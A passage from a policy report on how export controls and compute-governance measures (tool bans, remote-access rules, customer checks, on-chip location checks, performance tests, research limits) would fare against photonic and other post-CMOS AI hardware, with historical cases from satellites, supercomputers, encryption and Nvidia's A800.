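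Controls on advanced CMOS would therefore only partly cover photonics. The bill would restrict lasers, some stacked packaging and the immersion machines that print 28-nanometer control chips. It would leave out dry lithography, most wafer bonding and optical testing, which make up most of what a fab needs to make the optical grid itself.

### Whether China could keep its machines running

A sales ban leaves existing machines in place, so restricting their servicing may matter more. CNAS cites an expert who says ASML must maintain its machines about every six months, and it argues that cutting off this maintenance would badly degrade China's fleet within a year. American toolmakers are already barred from servicing tools in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so.

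ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would stop. Most of the engineers who do this work in China are Chinese, and many are subcontractors, so a fab could hire them directly. Parts would be harder to replace, but Beijing RSLaser might supply light sources, and unauthorized parts makers are common in the industry. It is also unclear whether the Japanese and American companies that make the current light sources would have to stop deliveries.

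For photonics, ChinaTalk's doubts are more convincing than CNAS's prediction. Dry machines are simpler, many are 20 years old, and brokers sell used ones and spare parts around the world. A servicing ban would also apply mainly to fabs that make advanced chips, a few named companies and Chinese toolmakers. A photonic fab outside those groups would lose service only on the tools that the bill restricts across all of China.

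### The reply from toolmakers and allies

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). CNAS answers that China has pursued its own chip industry for more than a decade and will continue whatever anyone sells it. Both can be right, because the government's goal may stay the same while sales limits make Chinese fabs more willing to try local machines. The fabs have little reason to use those machines while ASML will sell them better ones.

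How much a ban speeds up substitution depends on the tool. Chinese etching and deposition machines are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, according to ChinaTalk, but Chinese lithography machines are not. A ban on laser reactors would probably speed up substitution, as Dassen fears, because AMEC already builds a closely related product and the ban would give it customers who had no other choice.

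The Dutch government objects more to Washington making the decision than to the aim. A ministry spokesperson called measures that reach beyond US borders "unacceptable between partners." The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill goes "far, far too far" and could end ASML's business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Dutch members of parliament then wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner has said that allies should agree on export limits through consultation.

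The objections may be having some effect. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said in December that the bill was too broad and might not make it into the annual defense bill, which could delay it until next year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expects enough support for some further limits.

The United States has tried to compel allies before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered European subsidiaries of American companies to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and the United States dropped the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the present case is milder, since the Netherlands and Japan have negotiated over chip tools for years and have more at stake commercially than in national security.

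Controls on photonic tools would need a different set of allies. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names ASML, Nikon and Canon as the MATCH Act's main targets. For photonics, the most important countries would include Germany, Austria and France, and their companies would give up sales to prevent something that probably won't happen.

### What it would cost

The five leading toolmakers (ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA) sold $38 billion of equipment to Chinese firms in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to CNAS. Some of the increase came from Chinese firms stockpiling ahead of expected controls, so the 2024 figure probably overstates what the toolmakers would lose in a normal year.

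Nobody publishes separate figures for mature and advanced use, partly because one machine can do both. The American Enterprise Institute report allows a rough estimate for immersion lithography. ASML shipped 374 deep-ultraviolet machines in 2024, including 129 immersion systems. About 90 of the immersion systems went to China, at a cost of $5 billion to $7 billion. The report estimates that those 90 could expose several million wafers of 7-nanometer chips.

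Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million AI dies. About 80 large dies fit on a wafer, so if 20 percent work, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers to meet the target. That is about 3 percent of the capacity of the machines bought in 2024, taking "several million" wafers to mean three million. Even if the machines ran at a third of their theoretical rate, the share would be only 10 percent. The rest of the capacity must go to memory, phone chips and mature products, or stand idle.

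This result supports both sides of the argument. It means that a ban on immersion machines would mostly stop sales that have nothing to do with AI, but also that a handful of diverted machines could supply Huawei, so rules that depend on the buyer's honesty are risky.

| Extension | Yearly sales at risk, at 2024 levels | Research lost if budgets fall in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| All tools from the five companies | Up to $38 billion | About $4 billion to $6 billion |
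| ASML's immersion machines | $5 billion to $7 billion | About $0.8 billion to $1 billion |
| Reactors for indium phosphide lasers | Well under $1 billion | Under $0.1 billion |

The research figures assume that toolmakers spend 10 to 15 percent of revenue on research, roughly what the five did in 2024, with ASML at the top of the range. The last row is an upper bound, since Aixtron's revenue from all its products worldwide was €633 million that year. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a higher figure for ASML, up to $9 billion, because the bill would also end some servicing.

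Companies might not cut research that much. The AI boom has created so much demand elsewhere that China's share of ASML's revenue has fallen from more than a third in 2024 to about a fifth. A ban would therefore hurt ASML less now than two years ago, and less than it would after the boom if other customers cut their orders.

The effect on ordinary products depends mostly on whether the controls cover dry lithography machines. Cars use many cheap chips from mature Chinese fabs. When China blocked exports from the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia's Chinese plant in October 2025, Honda had to stop production at a factory in Mexico. A ban on dry lithography wouldn't stop existing fabs at once, but it would make it harder for them to expand or replace worn-out machines. Limits on tools for making lasers would affect telecom firms first. They would also affect some medical devices, since pulse oximeters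 and eye scanners use light sources grown in similar reactors.

### Retaliation through materials

China has already responded to equipment controls by restricting exports of materials. On December 3, 2024, the day after BIS announced its new equipment rule, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce but kept its licensing system, which lets it slow shipments without announcing anything.

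The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete ban on gallium and germanium would cut US output by about $3.4 billion a year. That is small for the American economy, but it is at least about half of what ASML earned from immersion machines in China. China produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium, so buyers could not easily switch suppliers.

A control on photonic tools would invite China to retaliate by restricting materials the photonics industry needs. Gallium goes into lasers and LEDs, and germanium into light detectors and optical fiber. China's export licensing for indium phosphide also covers trimethylindium, a gas used in the reactors that make laser material. If Germany stopped selling these reactors to China, China could make them difficult to run in other countries by withholding the gas. AXT, a Californian company and one of the main suppliers of indium phosphide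 wafers, makes them in Beijing and needs Chinese permits to ship them abroad.

This threat is limited because each time China withholds a material, foreign buyers have more reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, much as tool bans give Chinese fabs a reason to buy from AMEC. But refineries take years to build, and in the meantime companies that make optical links for AI data centers would face the shortage.

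### Narrower choices

| Choice | What it could achieve against photonic hardware | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all mature and photonic tools | Slower growth and gradual wear of Chinese fabs | Up to $38 billion in yearly sales; large existing stock |
| Controls on a few tools without substitutes | Delay while the process is still in development | A few machines are enough for volume production |
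| Controls on named buyers | Pressure on known photonic companies | Shell companies; the same line makes telecom chips |
| Servicing limits | Gradual loss of immersion capacity for control chips | Allied consent; weak for dry machines |
| Reporting without a ban | Early warning | Doesn't stop any sale |

A control on a few tools would work best if it were narrower than the current 3B001. Aixtron sells separate reactors for nitrides, which go mostly into LEDs and power chips, and for arsenides and phosphides, which go into many lasers. BIS and allied governments could apply strict controls only to arsenide and phosphide reactors built for large wafers. This would still restrict telecom laser production, so the case for doing it before photonic processors show commercial promise is weak.

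Buyer-based controls cost less, but CSIS reports industry accounts that SMIC, Huawei and others used shell companies and partner firms to get restricted equipment. When a commenter raised the risk that fabs would resell machines inside China, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that suppliers usually have staff on site. That helps with complex tools but helps less in photonics, because an engineer who visits a fab to repair an etcher can't easily tell whether the wafers will become data links or processors. The two differ mainly in their pattern, and the same company may sell both, as Lightelligence does.

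BIS has also allowed sales under conditions. Its 2024 rule created license exceptions for some high-bandwidth memory and for certain fabs, and the memory exception has extensive restrictions and reporting requirements, according to Blank Rome (2024), a law firm. A similar exception for photonic equipment could let companies keep selling reactors and assembly machines if they reported the model, the buyer and the site once a year.

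Reporting is the most attractive of these choices while displacement remains unlikely. The toolmakers already have the information because they install the machines, and they would lose sales only if Chinese buyers disliked the disclosure enough to go elsewhere. If a fab with no telecom customers suddenly bought several laser reactors and fiber-alignment machines, that would be a useful warning, possibly before the first chips appeared. The reports would be of little use unless Germany took part, since Aixtron and ficonTEC are based there, and even then they would miss everything Chinese fabs bought from AMEC.

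## Controls that do not depend on how the chip is made

Rules on chips and chipmaking machines have to describe the hardware, and a new technology may not fit the description. Governments could instead regulate the data centers where AI runs, the customers who rent them, the developers who train models, or the performance of the finished machine. These measures depend less on how chips are made, but most still assume something about digital CMOS, even if only in their unit of measurement.

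### The remote-access rule

The November 2026 rule comes closer than any other US control to regulating computing power itself. Anyone who exports, resells or transfers a controlled AI chip needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. This applies wherever the data center is. US export law generally treats being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it, so sellers can't avoid the requirement by not asking where a chip will go.

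If a data center starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after the chips are sold, its owner or operator needs a license, even if someone else imported the chips, according to Morrison Foerster. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face "future export restrictions." The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

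"Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP, the US measure of chip speed, or about 760 H200s. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed many countries 790 million each, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, so the new threshold is about 1.5 percent of one country's quota. Running at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, 760 H200s would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. That is enough computing power to run many models and train modest ones, but hardly enough to train frontier models.

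A Chinese company could try to stay below the threshold by spreading its work over several sites. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the rule counts data centers together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole." It is less clear whether this covers sites that exchange data only occasionally. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites INTELLECT-1, a model whose training sites synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Developers have trained models of up to 10 billion weights this way, over ordinary internet connections and across continents.

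The rule restricts the supply of chips to the data center rather than their rental, because BIS has long held that renting out computing power is not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* reports that BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. The rule therefore doesn't stop anyone from renting out photonic processors that fall outside the AI chip entries.

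The penalty also assumes that data centers will want more American chips. A Malaysian operator that could buy good photonic processors from Shanghai would have less to fear from losing Nvidia's. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists other possible penalties, including import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Those restrictions would still work after a change of hardware, but they would punish a whole country for what one operator did.

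BIS could extend the rule to any American part that goes into such a data center, including memory, network switches and ordinary servers, much as it already does for supercomputers in China. This would cover many photonic data centers, because photonic processors need ordinary electronics beside them, but it wouldn't cover one built entirely from Chinese parts. The extended rule would also need a different threshold, because TPP doesn't reliably measure the performance of photonic processors.

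### Checking customers

Cloud companies can check who rents their machines, much as banks check who opens an account. They would ask for each customer's identity, owners, key staff and purpose, and could refuse or suspend suspicious customers. The January 2026 US license conditions already require Chinese buyers of H200-class chips to screen remote users and keep out unauthorized ones (Federal Register, 2026).

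These checks would work much the same if the machine computed with light, but providers would have to measure use differently. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. But an hour on a photonic processor might be equivalent to ten hours on a GPU, or to half an hour, depending on the model. Providers could instead use the customer's bill, a cruder measure that would not depend on the type of chip, although the limit would need lowering as computing became cheaper.

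Customers can also avoid detection by dividing a job among several providers. Ansari cites a calculation that training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, could have been split into 58 runs of 10²² operations each. Providers would have to share information to notice the split. Checks on renters also do not cover companies that own their machines.

A provider can also try to infer what a customer is doing without reading its data. Classifiers have recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use, network traffic and memory bandwidth. Even at that accuracy, most alarms can be false if the activity is rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are of the kind a regulator is looking for, and the classifier is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds, it will flag 95 of the 100 but also 495 other jobs, so only 16 percent of its alarms will be correct. Nobody has systematically tested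 such classifiers against customers who disguise their work, and one trained on GPU data would need retraining from scratch for photonic or analog hardware.

### Looking for large buildings

A government can require owners to report any data center above a certain electrical load, and can look for undeclared ones through grid records and infrared images. Inspectors can use the reports to decide where to go, though reporting alone stops nothing. Ansari rates power monitoring as usable now for coarse detection, but it can't distinguish AI from climate simulation or other heavy computing. No published study gives its rate of false alarms.

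Monitoring data centers by their power use relies on large-scale AI needing a lot of electricity. Suppose a government requires reports from every data center that draws 50 megawatts or more, and a 100-megawatt site holds enough chips to train a frontier model. If new hardware makes the whole site ten times as efficient, the same work takes 10 megawatts, and the site no longer has to report. The government could lower the threshold to 10 megawatts, but it would then receive reports from many ordinary data centers, and an undeclared site would be hard to tell apart from a factory that draws as much power.

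The gain would have to apply to the whole site, however. If new processors used a tenth of the power but did only the part of the work that accounts for 60 percent of the site's load, the total would fall to 46 megawatts:

100 × (0.4 + 0.6/10) = 46.

Companies at the frontier would probably use any gain in energy efficiency to do more computing, so their sites would stay large and visible. The danger is at smaller sites, because a tenfold gain could let a 10-megawatt building do what a 100-megawatt one does today. This matters if a regulator worries about a fixed level of capability rather than about who is ahead.

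A data center's size might remain a useful sign of large-scale computing for longer than its power use. Optical parts are much larger than transistors, so a photonic data center could use a tenth of the electricity but still need more than a tenth of the space. A superconducting data center would need a large refrigeration plant, which would be easier to notice than its processors.

### Duties on developers

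Laws can also put duties on whoever trains or releases a model. The EU's AI Act does this for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a California law passed in 2025 for those trained with more than 10²⁶. Such laws can require tests, reports and security measures, and the EU can restrict a model's sale. These laws don't stop a Chinese developer from serving Chinese users.

The EU threshold counts floating-point operations, which are calculations with numbers in a particular digital format. On a literal reading, a model trained with light or analog currents might have used almost none. Kashif and colleagues similarly warn that such thresholds could miss neuromorphic chips entirely.

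For ordinary language models, regulators could count the operations in the model's mathematics instead of those in the hardware. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, whatever hardware it runs on. This formula would fail for a training method that worked quite differently, and some post-CMOS hardware may need one. In such cases, the European Commission can still designate a model below the EU's compute threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. California's law puts its heavier duties on frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, and that revenue test does not depend on hardware.

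### Oversight built into the chip

Chipmakers could add features that report where a chip is, record how much work it does or stop it from running without a valid license. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments with reliable information about chips might not need to extend export controls to more countries.

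Location checks are the closest to use. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2.

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometers of that server. Using several servers can narrow down the chip's location. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has the kind of secure circuits this method requires.

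These features would not carry over directly to a photonic or analog processor. In a GPU, the secure circuits and the arithmetic circuits are on the same die, so it is hard to remove one and keep the other. In a hybrid machine, the digital controller would hold the key, while a separate optical chip did most of the computing. The owner could connect the optical chip to another controller, and the original controller would still report its own location accurately even though it was no longer connected to the optical chip. To prevent this, a designer would have to tie the two parts together. Slight manufacturing differences between analog or optical chips could serve as a fingerprint, but they drift with temperature and age.

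Counting the work would also need a new method, because the H100's counters are for digital operations. On an optical chip, a counter could record how many lists of numbers pass through the converters and multiply that count by the number of weights in the grid. On Microsoft's optical machine, the signal goes around many times between conversions, so this counter would undercount unless it also recorded the number of rounds.

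Licensing makes a chip slow down or stop unless someone periodically renews its permission to run. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of the chip's essential logic. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need 400 million. That is 0.5 percent of the transistors in an H100, but it would be 40 percent of those in a control chip with a billion. Using fewer blocks would save space but leave an attacker fewer to defeat. A photonic version might instead cut off the laser, though many lasers are standard parts that an owner could replace.

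Analog memory allows a check that ordinary chips do not. Changing a stored weight usually takes a stronger electrical pulse than reading it, so a circuit could count the changes. Kashif and colleagues propose a similar statistic for neuromorphic chips, the share of weights that change during a set period. That share should be very small when a chip only runs a finished model and much larger when it is learning. A limit on changes could therefore prevent training but allow inference.

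Ansari's survey, the most systematic assessment of these ideas, sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Cloud records, physical inspections and ordinary export controls are usable now, and software location checks are nearly ready. Counters that owners can't falsify, proof of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off-switches all need research. A system in which several governments must approve each training run is speculative. The measures a treaty would need most are therefore generally the least mature.

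The survey does not systematically assess neuromorphic, quantum or optical hardware, so its ratings may not apply to post-CMOS machines. The ratings are also based on one researcher's reading of the literature rather than on tests. For existing chips, Ansari cites an estimate that developing the features would take 18 months to 4 years, and deploying them widely another 4 years. Ansari thinks governments may lose the leverage to require them between about 2032 and 2036. A change of hardware could end that leverage sooner.

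### A standard before mass production

Much of the four-year delay comes from waiting for buyers to replace old chips. Photonic processors could avoid most of that wait because almost none are in use yet. If a standard existed before mass production, nearly every photonic processor sold could meet it.

Such a standard could require each processor to have a unique identity, a controller that runs only signed software, and a secure link between that controller and the part that does the computing. It could also specify a counter suited to the device and leave room for a license check without turning it on. Companies would have to publish results from an agreed performance test. Kashif and colleagues also suggest a built-in energy ceiling, but that would have the same weakness as power reporting, because a more efficient machine could do more under the same ceiling.

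Writing the standard too early could lock in the wrong design, and the burden would fall on small companies that are still trying to make the hardware work. A mature-node controller would also be easier to attack than an advanced one, because its wires are wider and simpler to probe. Ansari argues that protection doesn't have to be perfect if tampering is expensive and leaves evidence that inspectors can find. But inspectors need access, and a Chinese company selling to Chinese customers would have no reason to adopt an American standard.

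### Measuring what a machine can do

Regulators could test how quickly a machine trains or serves a reference model to a required accuracy, instead of counting its operations. A photonic processor, which computes with light, would then get the same score as a GPU that did the job equally fast. The test could also fix the remote-access rule by changing its limit from 12 million TPP to the performance of 760 H200s on the reference model. If a photonic server were three times as fast as an H200 on that model, the limit would be about 253 servers.

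Test conditions can greatly change how efficient a chip appears. Kashif and colleagues compare IBM's NorthPole with an H100 on a language model with 3 billion weights and report that NorthPole produced about 73 times as many tokens per second per watt. But the 16 NorthPole cards processed 28 requests at once, while the GPU processed one, which left most of it idle. If the H100 had processed 28 requests at once, each as fast as the single request, it would have produced about 11,400 tokens per second. That is 16 tokens per second per watt, compared with 42 for NorthPole, a gap of less than threefold. This estimate is the best case for the GPU, and it is still rough because the two machines used different numerical precision.

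A small reference task would be worse. Kashif and colleagues suggest requiring manufacturers to publish the energy a chip uses per answer on a standard benchmark. Their example is recognizing handwritten digits, for which Intel's Loihi 2 needs about 0.0025 millijoules and a GPU needs 10 to 30. The GPU uses at least 4,000 times as much energy on that task, but this is almost no guide to the energy needed to run a large language model, which would not fit on Loihi 2.

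A useful test would fix the model, the accuracy, the number of users and the length of the text, and would measure the power the whole system uses. Training is harder to test, because a full training run for a frontier model takes months. Laboratories could time part of a run on a smaller model, but analog errors that do little harm there might ruin a larger one. Any reference model would also go out of date, and a transformer designed for GPUs might make a machine look weak even if it was very good at something else.

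Unlike entrants in public benchmarks, an exporter trying to avoid a license would want a low score. It could cheat by submitting a machine with poor software and releasing faster software after the sale. Updates can also raise performance by accident. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast one of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit.

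BIS could reduce this problem by using the best result that anyone has achieved on the hardware and requiring companies to report later improvements. Independent laboratories could check samples. The January 2026 conditions in the Federal Register already require a third-party laboratory to review every covered shipment of chips. A performance test still needs a working machine, whereas an official can calculate TPP from a datasheet, so BIS could keep TPP for digital chips and test only chips that do most of their arithmetic another way.

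### Limits on hardware research

Some people who fear superintelligent AI want to prevent new hardware from being developed rather than regulate it later. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, published a draft treaty that would ban the largest training runs and require monitoring of clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s. It would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them, because that research could make the other limits impossible to verify.

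The reasoning is sound if one accepts the purpose. Monitoring works while frontier AI needs thousands of rare chips, and a processor that could be made in old factories and used little electricity would undermine it. Of the measures here, only a research limit would be meant to prevent displacement. Inspectors would look at laboratories, grants, job advertisements and papers instead of large data centers.

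Verifying such a limit would be very hard. A photonics group can be a dozen people using a commercial foundry's design kit, and much of its work would look the same if the goal were faster telecom links. The treaty banning biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after joining it. China would also have to give up the photonic computing laboratory it has just opened in Shanghai. A ban that excluded China would hold back Lightmatter and Lumai while Lightelligence continued its work.

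| Measure | What it observes | What it can stop | What it still assumes about hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule | Users of foreign data centers | Supply of chips to the site | Chips are on the US list and rated in TPP |
| Customer checks | Renters, their owners and purposes | Rentals | Chip-hours measure computing |
| Power and size reports | Electricity, heat, buildings | Nothing directly | Large-scale AI needs a lot of power |
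| Developer duties | Training runs and models | Release in the regulator's market | Training consists of digital operations |
| On-chip oversight | Location and work done | Use of the chip | Secure circuits and arithmetic share a die |
| Performance tests | Speed on a reference model | Exports of fast machines | Useful hardware runs today's models |
| Research limits | Laboratories and publications | Development in member countries | Other limits use H100s as their unit |

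### Intrusion and dormant powers

Chip controls affect few people directly. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023. Customer checks and workload monitoring would affect far more people, including researchers and small firms that rent machines for harmless reasons. A rule that covers a wider range of hardware is likely to include more of these users. The records from these checks and monitoring could reveal trade secrets, and a government could use them to watch its critics.

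Another objection to remote off-switches is that whoever controls the licenses could shut down another country's computers. Foreign buyers already worry about this. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which the company denied having. Ansari describes a proposal to require the approval of several governments, but nobody has worked out the details.

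Supporters can reply that governments could prepare these measures now and leave them switched off until an agreed trigger occurs. O'Gara and colleagues argue that researchers should build tools that governments "can choose to use (or not use) in the future," because hardware takes too long to change once the need is obvious. That is a good reason to develop the tools early, but it is less reassuring to people who doubt that a government would leave them unused.

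The case for keeping controls dormant is much stronger for laws and tests than for hardware. An unused reporting law collects no data, and an unused performance test costs little beyond its upkeep. A dormant off-switch is already inside the chip, where a hacker might find it, and the owner may be unable to confirm that it is inactive. A government could write the reporting rules and test methods first, require a public vote before they took effect, and let buyers decide whether to accept location checks. It could leave off-switches at the research stage, although a later requirement would not affect machines already sold.

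## What it has cost to control technology too early or too late

Keeping a control ready but unused makes sense only if imposing it too early would do real damage. Critics say the United States did such damage when it controlled commercial satellites, computers and encryption in the 1990s. It has also acted too late, most recently with AI chips. The damage from both mistakes is hard to measure because markets and foreign rivals changed at the same time as the rules.

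### Satellites after 1999

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after launch. Engineers from two US companies, Loral and Hughes, reviewed China's account of the failure and, according to the Defense Department, very likely led Chinese engineers to the real cause. The same knowledge could improve ballistic missiles. Congress responded by classifying commercial satellites as munitions. From March 1999 satellite makers needed export licenses from the State Department, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), instead of the less strict ones from the Commerce Department.

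The best-known figures on what followed come from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007).

| US share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |

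The decline is 21 percentage points on the first measure but only 10 on the last. The last measure is probably the fairest guide to competitiveness, because two American companies, Iridium and Globalstar, launched dozens of small satellites in the late 1990s, which raised the earlier figures on the other measures. The Space Review gives a steeper fall, from 83 to 50 percent, but does not attribute all of it to export rules.

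Revenue figures also lag behind sales. Hoffner (2020) points out in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that the industry records revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, so many satellites launched between 1999 and 2001 were sold under the old rules. Orders are a more direct measure. Via Satellite (2000) reported that US firms won 75 percent of geostationary contracts from 1995 to 1999 but only 38 percent in the first seven months of 2000. This sharp drop fits the timing of the new rules, but a handful of contracts could have caused it.

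The State Department blamed foreign competition and technical faults in American satellites as well as regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. Hoffner also blames the dot-com collapse, during which Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt. The strongest evidence against blaming ITAR is that the US share of manufacturing revenue was returning to its old level by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, while the strict rules were still in force. Hoffner concedes the share might have been higher without them.

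In the Air Force study, companies reported that ITAR had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. That was about 17 percent of the industry's foreign sales but only around 1 percent of its total revenue. The State Department had rejected fewer than 1 percent of applications, and the companies mostly blamed slow processing, which can lose customers who won't wait for approval.

The French company Alcatel Space began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002 so that buyers could launch them on Chinese rockets. The satellites became the standard example of foreign competition created by US rules, but Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had dropped them by 2013. The State Department found that the most profitable model contained American parts that had needed licenses all along. Lasting competition is more likely in components. The Air Force study describes a European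 star tracker, a camera used to determine which way a spacecraft is pointing, that engineers redesigned without American parts. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), 128 organizations said the controls had helped create foreign competitors, though many of them would have gained from looser rules.

The law kept American satellites off Chinese rockets, but China already had the engineers' advice. Its Long March rockets flew from late 1996 to August 2009 without a failure. Hoffner also notes that the breach involved rocket data, which the satellite license had never covered. Congress could have tightened the rules on launch failure reviews without restricting satellite sales.

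The Departments of Defense and State's *Final Report to Congress* (2012) identified two types of satellite that were not purely military. Congress then let most commercial satellites return to Commerce Department control in November 2014, more than 15 years after they had left it, but kept the ban on sales to China.

### Computers that outgrew their limits

The United States restricted fast computers mainly to stop other countries from using them to design nuclear weapons and run military operations. It measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the limits from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 190,000 MTOPS for sales to China and Russia in 2002. The government therefore had to double the limit about once a year.

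The 2001 list in *Category 4* covered digital computers above 6,500 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). By 2004, most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. An exception let exporters send machines of up to 85,000 MTOPS to China without a license, so the low threshold blocked fewer sales than it otherwise would have. It still took up officials' time. In January 2002 they had about 700 overdue inspections of exported computers, and some of those computers were no longer fast enough to need a license.

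Buyers could also get around the controls by connecting ordinary machines. In December 2000 GAO called the controls ineffective because engineers had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from uncontrolled parts, while the limit for a single machine going to China was 28,000. Some targets evaded the rules, as Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov did when it obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licenses.

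Yet there is little evidence that these outdated controls cost American companies much. In 1998 GAO reported that US manufacturers had lost no sales to foreign competitors in the group of countries that included China and Russia, because foreign firms offered little competition. The controls' larger weakness was their unclear purpose. GAO told Congress in May 2000 that the executive branch had not clearly explained which security interests the limits protected, so nobody could say at what speed the limits should be set.

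### Encryption with short keys

The US government also classed strong encryption as a munition so that its intelligence and law enforcement agencies could keep reading messages. It made products with short keys easier to export. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and an *n*-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), products with 40-bit keys could generally move to the Commerce Department's lighter export controls. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

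In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found a 40-bit encryption key in three and a half hours with about 250 university computers. Tech Monitor reported that the National Research Council had already recommended making products with 56-bit keys easy to export and raising the limit as technology improved. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. The government relaxed its controls on 56-bit products later that year and lifted most of the remaining controls in 2000. The Congressional Research Service judged in *Encryption Technology* (2001) that the new policy seemed to satisfy industry.

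US export controls could not keep strong encryption from foreigners who were determined to get it. An American programmer had released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. But the controls also led American companies to sell weaker versions of their web browsers overseas. This probably delayed strong encryption for ordinary foreign users, which was a partial success for the intelligence agencies.

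Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* reported that export controls on encryption could cost US companies as much as $60 billion in sales by the end of the 1990s. There is no evidence that losses came near that figure, and American firms still dominated the software market when the controls ended. But the controls weakened security long afterward, because programmers had built support for the weak "export" keys into their products. In 2015, 15 years after the rule ended, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted these keys and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

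### Milling machines for Soviet submarines

In 1982 and 1983 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine shipped four large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. The Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg supplied the controllers. The machines could shape submarine propellers precisely enough to make them quieter, and the US and allied navies relied on propeller noise to track Soviet submarines.

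CoCom, the Western allies' export control group, already banned such sales, but the companies evaded the ban by describing the machines as a simpler model. The failure was therefore in enforcement, not in the rule's timing. An employee of a trading company that had arranged the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985, and the public learned of it in 1987. By then the shipyard had been using the machines for years. Congress barred both companies from selling to the United States for three years, but the machines remained in Leningrad.

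It is uncertain how much the machines mattered, because Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived, and an American spy, John Walker, had already told Moscow how easily the US Navy could hear them. The case still has a close modern parallel. In 2025 CSIS reported that TSMC had made more than two million dies for Huawei's AI chips, which Huawei ordered through other companies despite US controls.

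### A year of chips just under the limit

The 2022 chip rules were late. Nvidia's A100, one of their main targets, had been on sale since 2020. According to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, BIS began drafting the first rule only in spring 2022, drawing partly on public comments it had collected in 2018.

The first limits also left a gap because they applied only to chips that were both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the A100's data links, kept its arithmetic speed the same and sold the result to China as the A800. It later modified the H100 in the same way and sold it as the H800. Goujon and Kleinhans (2023) calculate in *All In* that the A800 had the same total processing performance (TPP) as the A100, 4,992. The revised rule stopped sales of the A800 and H800 to China in October 2023, about a year after the first rule.

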